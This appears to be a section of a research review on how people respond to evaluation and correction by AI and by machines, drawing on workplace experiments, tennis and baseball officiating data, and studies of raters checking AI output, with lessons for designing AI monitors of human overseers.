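In *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026) isolated the effect of the label by asking 192 Hungarian employees to imagine a performance review from their supervisor. Everyone read the same review, which praised them for meeting deadlines and asked them to pay more attention to joint discussions and communication, but they read different accounts of how the supervisor had produced it. Participants rated their reactions from 1 to 7, with 4 on the motivation scale meaning no change.

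| How the supervisor produced the review | Willingness to correct the mistake | Effect on work motivation | Likelihood of asking the supervisor for help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrote it personally | 6.02 | 4.79 | 5.31 |
| Wrote it, then refined it with AI | 5.56 | 4.68 | 4.82 |
| Reviewed and approved an AI's text | 5.18 | 4.30 | 4.57 |
| Sent an AI's text unchanged | 4.43 | 3.66 | 3.43 |

Participants' responses to text that the supervisor wrote and refined with AI did not differ reliably from their responses to purely human text. Participants were more likely to ask for help when the supervisor had only reviewed the AI's text than when the supervisor had sent it unchanged, but they were not reliably more willing to correct the mistake. Anxiety about AI explained little of this.

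These differences are large for a change of label, and they probably overstate what would happen at work, because participants were predicting their reactions to an imaginary supervisor. Only 64% could say correctly how the review had been produced, and the differences were larger among them. Participants may have objected more to the supervisor's lack of effort than to the AI. An overseer has less reason to feel neglected by an AI monitor that reports under its own name, since no supervisor was supposed to write those messages.

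Some people may find criticism easier to take from a machine. *A Human-Machine Comparative Study on Employee Motivation for Performance Improvement* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2024) describes four experiments, each with 128 to 160 participants, in which an AI or a human evaluator told people they had done badly. In the second, employees did either an objective task (forecasting sales) or a subjective one (resolving a conflict between colleagues). They all then read that they had done worse than 80% of their colleagues, regardless of their answers. On the objective task, those criticized by the AI reported more motivation to improve than those criticized by the human (5.71 compared with 4.60, out of 7). On the subjective task, those criticized by the human reported more (6.13 compared with 5.63).

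In the third experiment, the AI's advantage on objective tasks was clear, but the human's advantage on subjective tasks could have been due to chance. Participants criticized by the AI were also more inclined to attribute the result to themselves on objective tasks and less inclined to on subjective tasks, which is a possible explanation for the pattern. Differences in how fair or accurate they thought the feedback was did not explain it. Both advantages appeared again in the fourth experiment, where participants received comments on their actual answers.

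In the second and fourth experiments, the type of task had little effect on how people took criticism from the AI but a large effect on how they took it from a person. So the results may reflect resentment of a person who ranks others on a calculation more than trust in machines. Wang and colleagues measured motivation with only two questions, about wanting to improve and to reach higher goals, and did not test whether anyone improved. In the fourth experiment, members of the research team played the part of the AI.

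These results conflict less with the Hungarian ones than they first appear to, because the review that Marót and colleagues used criticised how people communicate, which is subjective. The debt collectors' results are harder to reconcile, because the collectors received specific corrections and the AI label still did some harm, though whether a phone call was persuasive is also partly subjective.

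Oversight involves both factual and debatable judgments. Reviewers may accept an AI's criticism at least as readily as a manager's on a factual question, such as whether line 14 of a script deletes active customers. But it is often debatable whether the agent went further than its user would have wanted, and a senior colleague's comment may influence reviewers more than an AI's on that question.

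### Expecting an AI to judge the work

Researchers can separate the effect of expecting an AI's evaluation from the effect of receiving it by measuring the work before anyone gets feedback. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,491 people in the United States who volunteered online to write a message encouraging donations to a food bank. Some learned that a group of people would rate their message, and others learned that an AI would. In both conditions, some participants could also earn up to a dollar depending on the rating, plus ten dollars if their message was among the 20 best.

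Performance pay raised effort, adding about 42 seconds (14%) to volunteers' writing time when humans judged them and about 26 seconds (9%) when an AI did. Paid volunteers with an AI judge wrote for about 23 seconds less than those with human judges, a borderline statistically significant difference. Among unpaid volunteers, the difference was only about 7 seconds and could easily be chance.

These averages combine different results for more and less committed volunteers. Before the task, Abel and colleagues asked volunteers how strongly the government should prioritise food shortages over other social problems. Among those with below-median support, AI evaluation cut writing time by 36 seconds without pay and 40 seconds with pay, or 12 to 14%. It had no detectable effect on the more committed half. The less committed volunteers also spent less time on the optional task of suggesting hashtags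 when they were unpaid and evaluated by AI.

One possible reason for the drop is that volunteers doubted the AI's competence and saw little point in polishing a message if the AI couldn't recognise a good one. Volunteers did rate the AI as worse at identifying effective messages, as well as less fair. When Abel and colleagues controlled for doubts about competence, the unpaid gap among the less committed volunteers shrank from 41 to 31 seconds. Controlling for perceived fairness reduced it only to 38. Doubt about competence therefore explains only about a quarter of the gap, though that is more than perceived unfairness explains. These estimates are uncertain because the experiment didn't randomise what volunteers believed about the AI.

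The more committed volunteers doubted the AI about as much as the others did, yet they wrote for as long as they would have for a human judge. A poor opinion of the judge may matter mainly to people who have little other reason to try. If so, an AI monitor would reduce the effort of overseers who don't much care what they let through, but not the effort of conscientious ones. But committed people differ from others in many ways, and supporting government action on food shortages isn't the same as believing in one's job.

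Explaining the AI's criteria did not make people work harder for it. Another group of unpaid volunteers learned that the AI would judge how sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable their message was. They believed this, but they did not think better of the AI or write for longer. Frequent users of AI had a higher opinion of its ability to pick good messages, but they didn't work harder for it either. General familiarity with AI may not be enough to make overseers work as hard for an AI monitor as for a person.

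A week later, the volunteers learned whether their message had scored above or below the median for their group. They could then write a campaign slogan without pay. Among those who had been unpaid in the first task, people told by the AI that they had scored below the median spent about 13 seconds less on the slogan, or roughly a fifth less, than people told the same by human raters. Abel and colleagues describe this drop as statistically significant and the smaller drop among volunteers who had been paid as not significant. However, their standard error of 7.65 seconds gives the unpaid result a p-value of about 0.10, so it is only suggestive. Among people who scored above the median, it made no reliable difference whether the feedback came from the AI or from human raters.

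The negative feedback in this experiment only compared participants with others and gave no hint of how to improve. Such feedback from people did harm in Butler's classrooms. No experiment on expectation has tested feedback on what people missed.

### More output, for a judge who may not notice

Time alone can be a misleading measure of effort. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs, plus a $1 bonus for each caption ranked in the top 30% for its image. Half of the workers knew that ChatGPT would rank the captions, and the other half knew that a graduate student would. Nobody received feedback during the task, so this experiment also tests only the effect of expecting to be evaluated.

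Workers with the AI judge wrote longer captions than workers with a human judge (an average of 251 characters, compared with 229) and spent less time on each (85 seconds, compared with 94). They also pasted text into 20% of their captions, twice the rate of the other group. Almog and colleagues treat pasting as a sign of outside help, such as from a chatbot.

ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption out of nine, and they disagreed about whether the captions written for an AI judge were worse. ChatGPT gave those captions lower grades than the ones written for a human (6.05, compared with 6.32), while the students gave them slightly higher grades (5.07, compared with 4.97). Both ChatGPT and the students preferred longer captions, but when Almog and colleagues compared captions of equal length, both rated those written for the AI as worse, by 12 to 21% of a standard deviation.

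Workers wrote more, but the quality of their captions was lower for a given length. This result is less certain than a direct comparison would be, because it depends on adjusting for length and the type of judge affected how much people wrote. Someone who writes 250 characters for a student may be a different sort of worker from someone who writes 250 for ChatGPT. Without the adjustment, the human graders found no decline in quality.

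The captions may have been worse because people care more about a human's approval than an AI's. Workers with a human judge said a high score would make them happier, regardless of the money (4.41 out of 5, compared with 4.09 for workers with an AI judge). The extra pasting doesn't explain the lower quality, because captions with pasted text tended to get better grades.

An overseer could respond to an AI monitor in much the same way. Reviewers who have to justify each approval might write longer but less thoughtful justifications, which a manager could mistake for diligence. They might also ask a chatbot whether a script is safe. That could help them catch more dangerous scripts, but if the chatbot tends to miss the same things as the agent, the organisation loses its independent check. An evaluator who tests reviewers with seeded items should therefore record whether the reviewers had outside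 help.

### When people think the AI is competent and still object

*Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026) suggests that publishing an AI monitor's accuracy may not be enough to make overseers accept it, because they may object to more than its competence. In the experiment, 2,172 Dutch adults rated descriptions of workplaces that differed only in whether a new safety system used human supervisors, AI monitoring or both.

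Respondents in *Let Me Check on You* considered the AI systems as effective as human supervisors, but expected the jobs with AI monitoring to be less satisfying and meaningful. They also thought the systems were less respectful of workers' privacy and dignity. Combining the AI with human supervisors did not improve these opinions.

That last result seems to conflict with the Hungarian experiment, where a supervisor's involvement made people more receptive, but the supervisors had different roles. In the Hungarian experiment, the supervisor assessed the worker and an AI refined the written review, whereas in the combined safety system an AI watched the workers whatever the supervisors did. Adding a manager to an AI monitor might make the monitor's messages more welcome without making people any happier about being monitored.

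The respondents imagined jobs they didn't hold, and the systems were meant to prevent accidents, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would work less carefully.

### Whether to tell overseers that the monitor is an AI

Organisations have a strong financial reason to use AI evaluators even if people dislike them. Almog and colleagues paid $11.67 for ChatGPT to grade all the captions and $6,480 for the graduate students. Organisations may also be tempted to hide their use of AI, because the most productive debt collectors were those who received the AI's feedback and believed it came from a manager. They collected 6% more than colleagues who received the same kind of feedback and knew it came from an AI.

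An employer who does this is lying to employees about who judges them. Tong and colleagues don't recommend concealment, and they accept that employees have a right to know when machines monitor them. They argue that employers should also explain what the AI is for, because people who are told about it without an explanation assume the worst. Their experiment didn't test such an explanation. Abel and colleagues explained the AI's criteria to some volunteers, but this didn't make them more willing to work for it.

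Concealment is also unlikely to last. The debt-collection experiment ran for one month at a company that forbade employees to share their feedback with colleagues, and the AI assessed only as many calls as a manager could. Reviewers would soon realize that a monitor commenting on every approval, at any hour, wasn't a manager. They would then have reason to doubt all its earlier messages, and perhaps messages that managers did write. None of these experiments measured what happens after people discover the deception, so the 6% gain in the first month is weak evidence of a long-term benefit.

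A senior reviewer could instead discard the monitor's wrong findings and discuss the rest with the worker, making clear that an AI found them. This keeps the better information and has a person vouch for the criticism. Feedback to clinicians tended to work better when a respected colleague took part. A manager who signs the AI's messages without reading them would again be concealing their source. Reviewing every finding would be slow if the monitor comments on hundreds of decisions, so the senior reviewer might cover only serious mistakes and debatable ones.

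The monitor can also show its evidence. If it reports that line 14 of a script deletes active customers, the reviewer can check that line instead of trusting the AI's competence. Reviewers can't similarly check an AI's claim that a fundraising message lacks emotional impact.

Fear of replacement is harder to deal with. The debt collectors worried about it even though the company was using the AI to train them. Overseers have more reason to worry, because an AI that can tell a good approval from a bad one could often make the decision itself, as Anthropic's classifier already does. An organisation should be sure the monitor is there only to help reviewers before telling them so.

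### How far phone calls and captions resemble oversight

The debt collectors come closest to overseers in their working conditions. They did a real job for a month, handled many similar cases a day and received specific comments on their own mistakes. The managers who gave feedback had no say in promotions or dismissals, so the emails were feedback rather than evaluation with consequences. The caption writers and volunteers spent about an hour or less on the main task but, as with overseers, nobody could directly see how hard they were trying.

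The main difference from oversight is that the people in these experiments produced something, while an overseer judges what an AI has produced. Slightly less effort makes a caption slightly worse, but a reviewer who skims may miss nothing for weeks and then miss the one script that matters. Even for the fundraising messages, an extra 162 seconds of writing was associated with a rise in quality of only 0.08 standard deviations. Nobody knows how many more problems a reviewer misses when reading for 12% less time.

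None of the experiments measured sensitivity or a criterion either. An AI monitor might change the criterion in particular, if reviewers try to guess what the monitor would flag and block anything similar.

Overseers' job is also to look for an AI's mistakes. This could make them quicker than debt collectors to doubt an AI monitor, especially if the monitor and the agent they supervise come from the same company. It could also make them better at judging which of the monitor's criticisms deserve attention.

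Finally, the captions and fundraising messages had no right answer, so anyone who disliked a grade could blame the judge. Many of an overseer's mistakes are matters of fact, like many of the calls that machines now correct in tennis and baseball. An AI's verdict is harder to dismiss when the overseer can see that records were deleted.

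## Sports officials corrected by machines

Professional tennis and baseball provide the best evidence from real work on how experts respond when a machine corrects them. Officials make thousands of quick factual judgments, such as whether a ball landed in, and cameras record the right answer whether or not anyone challenges the call. Researchers can therefore measure how often officials' original decisions are wrong in each direction, such as calling a good ball out or an out ball in. Few employers could do this without planting test cases with known answers.

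Officials also make their calls before they see the machine's result, so it corrects them rather than advising them. When a player challenges a call and the machine's result differs, that result replaces the call in front of the players, the crowd and the television audience.

### Tennis officials became slower to call a ball out

In tennis, a ball that lands beyond the lines is out, and the player who hit it normally loses the point. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge an official's call using Hawk-Eye, which reconstructs the ball's path from six to ten cameras with an average error of 3.6 mm. They had two or three challenges per set and lost one only when Hawk-Eye upheld the call.

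Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied 698 men's matches from 2005 to 2008. Hawk-Eye recorded where the ball landed in all of them, but players could use it to challenge calls in only 589, not in the other 109. The researchers inferred the officials' initial calls from how each point played out and from challenge records, and checked their method against video.

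Without review, officials mistakenly called "in" about 25% of the balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. With review, that rate was 8.6 percentage points higher, after adjusting for ball speed, score and other features of the match. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of mistaken "out" calls was 4.1 points lower. On its own, this drop could be due to chance, but the rate also fell by 7.7 points for balls 20 to 40 mm inside, which is harder to explain by chance. The contrast between the two sides of the line was statistically significant (p = 0.034).

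Officials called more out balls in and fewer in balls out, as one would expect if they now needed more evidence before calling a ball out. There was no sign that they took less care because Hawk-Eye could catch their mistakes. For balls within 100 mm of the line, their overall error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference that could be due to chance. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) described an earlier version of the study, which reported an 8% drop in the overall mistake rate. The newer estimate is about the same size, but the researchers no longer treat it as a clear improvement.

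The average also combines calls on serves with calls on the slower shots that follow. The error rate rose by 7.3 points for serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, but fell by 2.3 points, a borderline result, for later shots that landed within 100 mm. Almog and colleagues suggest that extra care helps more with slower shots, which average about 83 km/h, compared with 150 km/h for serves. A reviewer can take minutes to read a script, so the prospect of correction might improve a reviewer's accuracy more than a line judge's, but only if the reviewer uses the extra time.

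Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye review at random, and nearly all the matches without it were played earlier. When the researchers compared only tournaments observed both with and without review, the contrast between the two sides of the line shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 points and could have been due to chance. Television replays had also exposed officials' mistakes before players could challenge calls. The comparison therefore shows what changed when officials who were already scrutinized could also be publicly overruled, and it may understate how strongly people would respond if nobody had checked them before.

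### Why a mistaken "out" call is harder to put right

If officials mistakenly call a ball in, play continues, and a reversal settles who won the point. If they mistakenly call it out, they stop a rally that should have gone on. Hawk-Eye can show that the ball was in but can't restart the rally, so the chair umpire must either replay the point or award it to a player, and either decision may start another argument. Almog and colleagues think officials became more reluctant to call balls out because they wanted to avoid this situation.

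Review corrected 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls within 100 mm of the line but only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls. Officials who only wanted fewer reversals should therefore have shifted towards calling balls out. They shifted towards "in" calls instead, which makes sense if they minded having an "out" call reversed much more than an "in" call.

Another explanation is that reversals by Hawk-Eye may have helped officials notice and offset a visual bias. Research on vision has found that people misjudge where moving objects land in a way that favours "out" calls. Among balls that landed within 20 mm of the line on either side, officials called 42.8% "in" without review and 49.0% with it. The researchers accept that they can't separate the effect of learning from that of embarrassment or the wish to avoid a dispute.

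After Hawk-Eye corrected a call, officials' later close calls in the same match shifted away from that mistake. Compared with challenges that upheld the same kind of call, a reversed "out" call was followed by an extra shift of 11.5 points towards calling balls in, and a reversed "in" call by an extra 6.7 points towards calling them out, though the second result was borderline. Officials may have reacted more strongly to reversed "out" calls. One analysis put the difference at 8.9 points per reversal, but it was not significant in the comparison with upheld challenges.

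An official who calls a ball out stops the rally, much as a reviewer who blocks a command stops the agent. If a monitor publicly overturned the reviewer's mistaken blocks, and each reversal led to a dispute with the developer whose work had been interrupted, the reviewer might start letting doubtful commands through. If the monitor halted only commands the reviewer had wrongly approved, the reviewer might become too quick to block. Whether the reviewer became more lenient or stricter would depend on what happens after each type of reversal, as well as on how often the monitor is right.

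### Whether the shift made review more valuable

The table shows the mistakes per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line, without statistical adjustment.

| | Without review | With review, initial calls | Corrected after a challenge | Left uncorrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistaken "in" calls | 5.6 | 6.2 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Mistaken "out" calls | 8.3 | 6.3 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| All mistakes | 13.9 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 9.0 |

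These figures allow a rough estimate of sensitivity (d') and criterion (c). If half of the balls landed out, officials began with a slight lean towards calling balls out (c of about −0.12) and ended with none. Their d' rose from about 2.2 to 2.3. The rise in d' is less certain because it depends on the fall in total errors, which, after adjustment, could be due to chance. Removing the lean without improving sensitivity would have reduced errors by only about 0.2 per 100 calls.

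Almog and colleagues also use these figures to show how an organisation could misjudge a correction system before buying it. Applying Hawk-Eye's correction rates to the old calls would predict 10.2 remaining mistakes per 100, but there were 9.0. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and corrections have no downside, this makes review worth about 32% more than predicted. But if a mistaken "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a mistaken "out" call, review is worth less than predicted, because officials now make more mistaken "in" calls.

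A dangerous command that gets through could easily do far more than four times as much harm as a needless block. An organisation that tested an AI monitor only on logs of past approvals would have the same problem as the buyer in this example, because reviewers might approve different commands once they knew the monitor could overrule them.

### Separating the boundary from its sharpness in baseball

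When a baseball batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an imaginary area above the plate. A pitch through the zone is a strike, which helps the pitcher's team, and a pitch outside it is a ball, which helps the batter. In 2026, Major League Baseball (MLB) introduced a camera system that can overturn these calls. According to the league's *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System*, only the batter, pitcher or catcher may ask for a review. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed.

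*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,114,256 called pitches from 2015 to August 2026 and 8,447 challenges from the 2026 season. The cameras overturned 53.6% of the challenged calls.

To separate a change in criterion from a change in sensitivity, the researchers fitted a curve to calls near each edge of the zone. In its simplest form, it is:

probability of a strike call = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(d + α)/σ))

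Here d is how many inches inside the edge the pitch crossed, and is negative for pitches outside. The boundary position, α, is how far outside the edge the umpire's own boundary lies. The transition width, σ, is how gradually calls change from balls to strikes around that boundary. If α is 1 inch and σ is 0.8 inches, the umpire calls strikes on half of the pitches that miss the edge by 1 inch, 27% of those that miss by 1.8 inches, and 73% of those that miss by 0.2 inches.

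A smaller α means a stricter criterion for strikes, and a smaller σ means greater sensitivity.

Umpires were already changing before 2026, so comparing that season with 2025 alone would have been misleading. Lee and colleagues instead fitted a trend to the previous eleven seasons and projected it forward one year. In 2026, umpires' boundaries were further in than the trend predicted, towards the machine's zone, both for the zone as a whole and for three of its four edges. The transition width was close to its forecast at every edge.

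The table shows errors on four types of pitch that crossed within three inches of an edge. It excludes pitches near the corners.

| Type of pitch | Outside pitches called strikes, 2015–25 | Outside pitches called strikes, 2026 | Inside pitches called balls, 2015–25 | Inside pitches called balls, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-seam fastball | 41.9% | 25.0% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| Sinker | 43.7% | 25.6% | 14.7% | 14.5% |
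| Curveball | 43.5% | 29.2% | 14.3% | 15.5% |
| Changeup | 40.8% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 18.1% |

Errors outside the zone fell sharply for every type of pitch, while errors inside it mostly held steady. For changeups, however, errors inside the zone rose, partly offsetting the drop outside it. If umpires had only moved their boundary inwards, errors inside the zone should have risen for the other pitches too, so umpires probably also judged more sharply than before. For four-seam fastballs, the transition width narrowed from an average of 1.00 inches in 2015 to 2025 to 0.82 inches in 2026. But umpires were already on course for this improvement before anyone could challenge their calls.

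MLB changed the strike zone when it introduced challenges, which complicates this comparison. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inside Baseball* that the rulebook zone is three-dimensional and depends on the batter's stance. The cameras instead use a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. A league official told the researchers that this zone is slightly smaller than the one umpires had been calling.

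Lee and colleagues tried to adjust their boundary estimates for the change in the zone. Even so, umpires may have called fewer strikes because of the smaller zone, the threat of reversal, or both. The table compares every season's calls with the 2026 zone, so some earlier "errors" were correct under the rules of the time.

Before 2026, umpires tended to call a smaller strike zone for batters with several All-Star selections than for other batters, which made batting easier for them. This gap narrowed in 2026, perhaps because umpires knew their calls could be corrected. But the game situation still influenced umpires, who called a wider zone when the batter had three balls and no strikes than when the batter had two strikes and no balls.

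### How long a correction lasts

In the tennis study, officials adjusted their calls during the match in which Hawk-Eye overruled them. Lee and colleagues could also test whether umpires' adjustments lasted into their next game. They compared calls made after a challenge overturned the umpire's decision with calls made after a challenge upheld it. They also compared calls at the edge of the strike zone where the challenge occurred with calls at the other three edges.

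After the cameras changed a ball to a strike, umpires called a wider strike zone at the edge nearest that pitch for the rest of the game (p = 0.014). After the cameras changed a strike to a ball, they seemed to call a narrower zone there, but this could have been due to chance (p = 0.145). The other edges showed no clear change, and umpires did not become consistently sharper or less sharp. At the start of their next game, before any new reversal, neither shift was detectable, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect.

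So umpires seem to have adjusted locally and temporarily after each reversal. This makes it less likely that they moved towards the machine's zone over the season by learning from one reversal after another. They may instead have changed their calls because they knew the new zone and expected challenges throughout the season.

The reversals showed umpires where one pitch had crossed the plate, but not how to judge the next one better. People also learned little from this kind of right-or-wrong feedback in the laboratory experiments on judgment. Similarly, if a monitor halted a dangerous deletion script without pointing to the line that made it dangerous, the reviewer might become stricter about deletion scripts for the afternoon but no better at reading them.

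### Players choose which mistakes officials hear about

Players challenged an average of 4.3 calls per game in 2026. A typical game has about 150 calls (Cho, 2024, *Essays on Human Capital*), so they challenged roughly 3% of them. Challenged calls were also more likely to be wrong than other calls. The cameras overturned more than half of them, while individual umpires were 91 to 96% accurate overall in 2025, according to fans' statistics cited by Wang and colleagues. An umpire who judged their own skill by challenges alone would therefore greatly underestimate it.

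Players also missed many errors. When the umpire's call was wrong by one to three inches, batters challenged about 19 to 30% of the time, and the pitcher's team about 31 to 65%. Challenges depended more on how likely the call was to look wrong from the field than on how far off it was. As a result, umpires got the least feedback on mistakes that also misled the players.

The stakes also affect which calls are worth challenging. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) contrasts two first-inning strikes, both thrown with two outs. One ended the inning with two runners on base, and the other was the first pitch to a batter with the bases empty. Overturning the first would have been worth far more, and a team that wastes a challenge may not have one left for a call like that later. Yet Lee and colleagues found that players were only slightly more cautious with their last challenge.

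An umpire who mistakenly calls a ball is more likely to be reversed than one who makes an equally large mistake by calling a strike, because the pitcher's team challenges more readily. In 2026 figures from Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, catchers won 59.4% of their 2,296 challenges, while batters won 47.4% of their 2,064.

According to Almog and colleagues' summary, *Avoiding Being Caught* (Michopoulos et al., 2026) found that uneven pressure from challenges can shift umpires' decision thresholds during a game. Such pressure would be a poor reason to change a threshold, because the location of a pitch doesn't depend on who is likely to challenge the call.

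Overseers could face the same imbalance. When a reviewer blocks a developer's command, the developer knows at once and has a reason to appeal. But if the reviewer mistakenly approves a script that deletes customers' records, those customers may never find out who approved it. If a monitor examined only contested decisions, the reviewer would hear mostly about needless blocks and might start approving more commands. An AI monitor can avoid this by checking every decision or a random sample.

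MLB didn't design its challenge system to teach umpires. Wang and colleagues report that 54% of players and coaches preferred challenges, 38% preferred to leave every call to the umpire, and 8% preferred full automation. The format also kept players' skill at influencing and contesting calls part of the game. Some umpires would reportedly rather have the machine make every call than face challenges, which suggests that public correction can make people less willing to keep making judgments themselves.

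### Private grading by camera

Umpires received private feedback from cameras long before machines publicly overruled them. According to *Umpire Analytics* (Mills, 2017), the league began installing a system called QuesTec in 2001 and later used it in 13 ballparks. QuesTec recorded where each pitch crossed the plate, and the league sent umpires the results on disc. Some umpires never received their discs, and those who did could ignore them, as did Jerry Crawford, who said he threw his straight in the bin.

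QuesTec could still affect umpires who ignored the discs, because they knew which ballparks had the cameras. *Strike Three* (Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues, 2007) analysed every pitch from the 2004 to 2006 seasons and found that umpires were more likely to call strikes for pitchers of their own race or ethnicity, but less so in ballparks with electronic monitoring (University of Texas at Austin, 2007). This bias was also smaller at well-attended games and when the next call could end the batter's turn. Since crowds had a similar effect to cameras, the improvement probably came from scrutiny rather than from anything umpires learned from the discs. Monitoring can therefore reduce bias even if people learn nothing from the feedback.

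In 2009, a more accurate system replaced QuesTec, and umpires could read a detailed report online after every game. Mills notes that their accuracy improved in the following years, and calls were still becoming sharper between 2015 and 2025, according to data from Lee and colleagues. These improvements are the most encouraging sign in baseball that regular private feedback might improve sensitivity. The reports covered every call, correct or mistaken, so umpires could look for patterns that a handful of challenges would never reveal.

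The evidence is weak, though, because every umpire received the reports. Younger umpires trained with the technology may have replaced older ones, and the league also used accuracy to evaluate staff. In an earlier study of QuesTec, cited by Lee and colleagues, Bradbury found some evidence that monitoring reduced shirking, but umpires also responded to the league's instructions about how to call the zone. No study here compares umpires who received private reports with similar umpires who did not.

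In both the tennis study and the 2026 baseball study, officials faced publicity, reversal and information about their mistakes together, so the results can't show how much of the response would remain if only the official saw the verdict. This matters for AI monitors, which could report to an overseer privately without reversing anything. A private message would spare the overseer embarrassment, so it might cause less defensive judgment, but it would also be as easy to ignore as one of Crawford's discs.

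### When umpires heard the machine's call first

Before MLB chose a challenge system, it also tried sending umpires the machine's call through an earpiece in some minor leagues. Umpires could overrule an obvious mistake but otherwise announced the machine's call. This advice had very different effects on skill than review had in tennis.

Cho studied more than 62,000 professional games from 2017 to 2023, comparing umpires who used the earpiece to umpires who never did. Accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points while umpires had the machine's help. When they later worked without it, they were 2.0 points less accurate than before they had used it, and 3.7 points less accurate on difficult pitches. After a full season with the machine, they were 3.6 points less accurate in their first game without it and still about 1.0 point less accurate at the end of the next season. Accuracy fell most among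 the most skilled umpires.

Lack of practice seems to explain only part of this. When the pandemic cancelled the 2020 minor-league season, umpires who missed the whole year were only 0.8 points less accurate in their first month back, a borderline result. Cho suggests that umpires may have had less reason to maintain their skills once they expected the machine to help.

Some of the decline could have other causes. From July 2021, the games with machine assistance used a wider and shorter strike zone, and umpires may have kept applying it in later games. In some ballparks, people plotted each pitch's location by hand, which made accuracy harder to measure. But the shape of the strike zone can't explain why umpires who had worked with the machine also had more of their calls on whether runners had reached first base safely overturned on video.

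Tennis officials showed no comparable loss of accuracy under review, perhaps because they still had to make every call themselves. The comparison spans different sports and periods, and the researchers did not test the tennis officials after removing review. Still, the comparison gives an organisation a reason to have reviewers commit to a decision before they see the monitor's verdict. If the verdict appeared beside the approval button, reviewers might become as dependent on it as the umpires were on the earpiece.

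## Experiments on people who check the work of AI

Line judges and most umpires make their own call before a machine corrects it, but people who check AI output start from something the AI has already produced, and often see its verdict too. There are many experiments on how well people do this, but most test how people use AI advice, and few tell participants whether their judgments were right. Only one study below showed people the results of their own checks of an AI agent's work, and it had no comparison group that didn't see the results. The other studies are more useful for showing what feedback would have to fix, and what can go wrong when someone tracks how often overseers follow the AI.

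### Assistance and the error-catching rate

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The tasks included spotting deceptive answers, unsafe plans by agents and false claims. In one condition, raters worked alone. In another, they chose among up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, each with a short rationale. In a third, Google's model Gemini split the question into subtasks and filled in those where its confidence was high, and the rater edited or completed the rest. Three raters formed a committee, and their most common answer counted as the committee's answer.

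| Assistance | Error-catching rate, alone | Error-catching rate, assisted | Overall accuracy, alone | Overall accuracy, assisted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet's candidate answers | 36.7% | 20.6% | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Gemini's subtasks | 36.2% | 21.8% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because the committees' gains on questions Sonnet got right nearly offset their losses on questions it got wrong. Sonnet alone got about 347 of every 1,000 questions wrong. Unassisted committees answered about 127 of those correctly, while assisted committees answered only about 71, a drop of nearly half. On the 653 questions Sonnet got right, assistance raised the committees' correct answers from about 498 to 546, so their total fell by only 8.

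When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time on a dataset about lying and 16% on one about values. The candidates appeared in random order and without confidence scores, so raters weren't simply taking the first option. Gemini often left raters little to do. On a set of questions about culture, it had already filled in 96% of the subtasks.

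Shi and colleagues warn against reading these comparisons between conditions as causal effects. On two datasets, the versions that answered alone could search the web but the assistants couldn't, so some raters got worse advice than the comparison implies. Results also varied a lot by task. Both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias, while Sonnet's candidates lowered it by 26 points on a set of factual questions.

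*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an earlier study with a similar method, found a milder version of the problem. On 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, seeing its top two answers raised raters' accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance, so the assistance didn't reliably help raters catch errors.

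In the dataset closest to the reviewer's job, committees judged whether an agent's plan was safe. Unassisted committees recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, while committees with the two kinds of assistance recognised 81.2% and 84.9%. Accuracy on safe plans rose with assistance. A lower threshold for approving plans would produce this pattern, though the committees' ability to tell safe plans from unsafe ones may have changed as well.

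Feedback could help a great deal if it taught raters when to trust themselves. Someone who always picked the right source, whether the unassisted committee or Sonnet, would score 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried to automate this choice, mostly using how confident each side was. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and other settings, the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. An AI monitor that had only these signals would also struggle to tell raters which of their disagreements with the AI were justified.

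### Showing evidence without a verdict

One form of assistance seems to avoid the trade-off, at least for a while. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked raters whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual raters averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of raters.

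Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for the difficult sentences. Raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdicts were 86% accurate when the fact-checker was right, compared with 71% for raters without help, but they were reliably less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw only search results and selected quotations were 79% accurate when it was right and 64% accurate when it was wrong. The latter was about the same as the 62% accuracy of raters without help.

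The help in this experiment came before the decision, so it was advice rather than feedback. The result still favours a monitor that quotes line 14 of the script over one that only gives a verdict, because a reviewer can use the quoted line even if the monitor misinterprets it.

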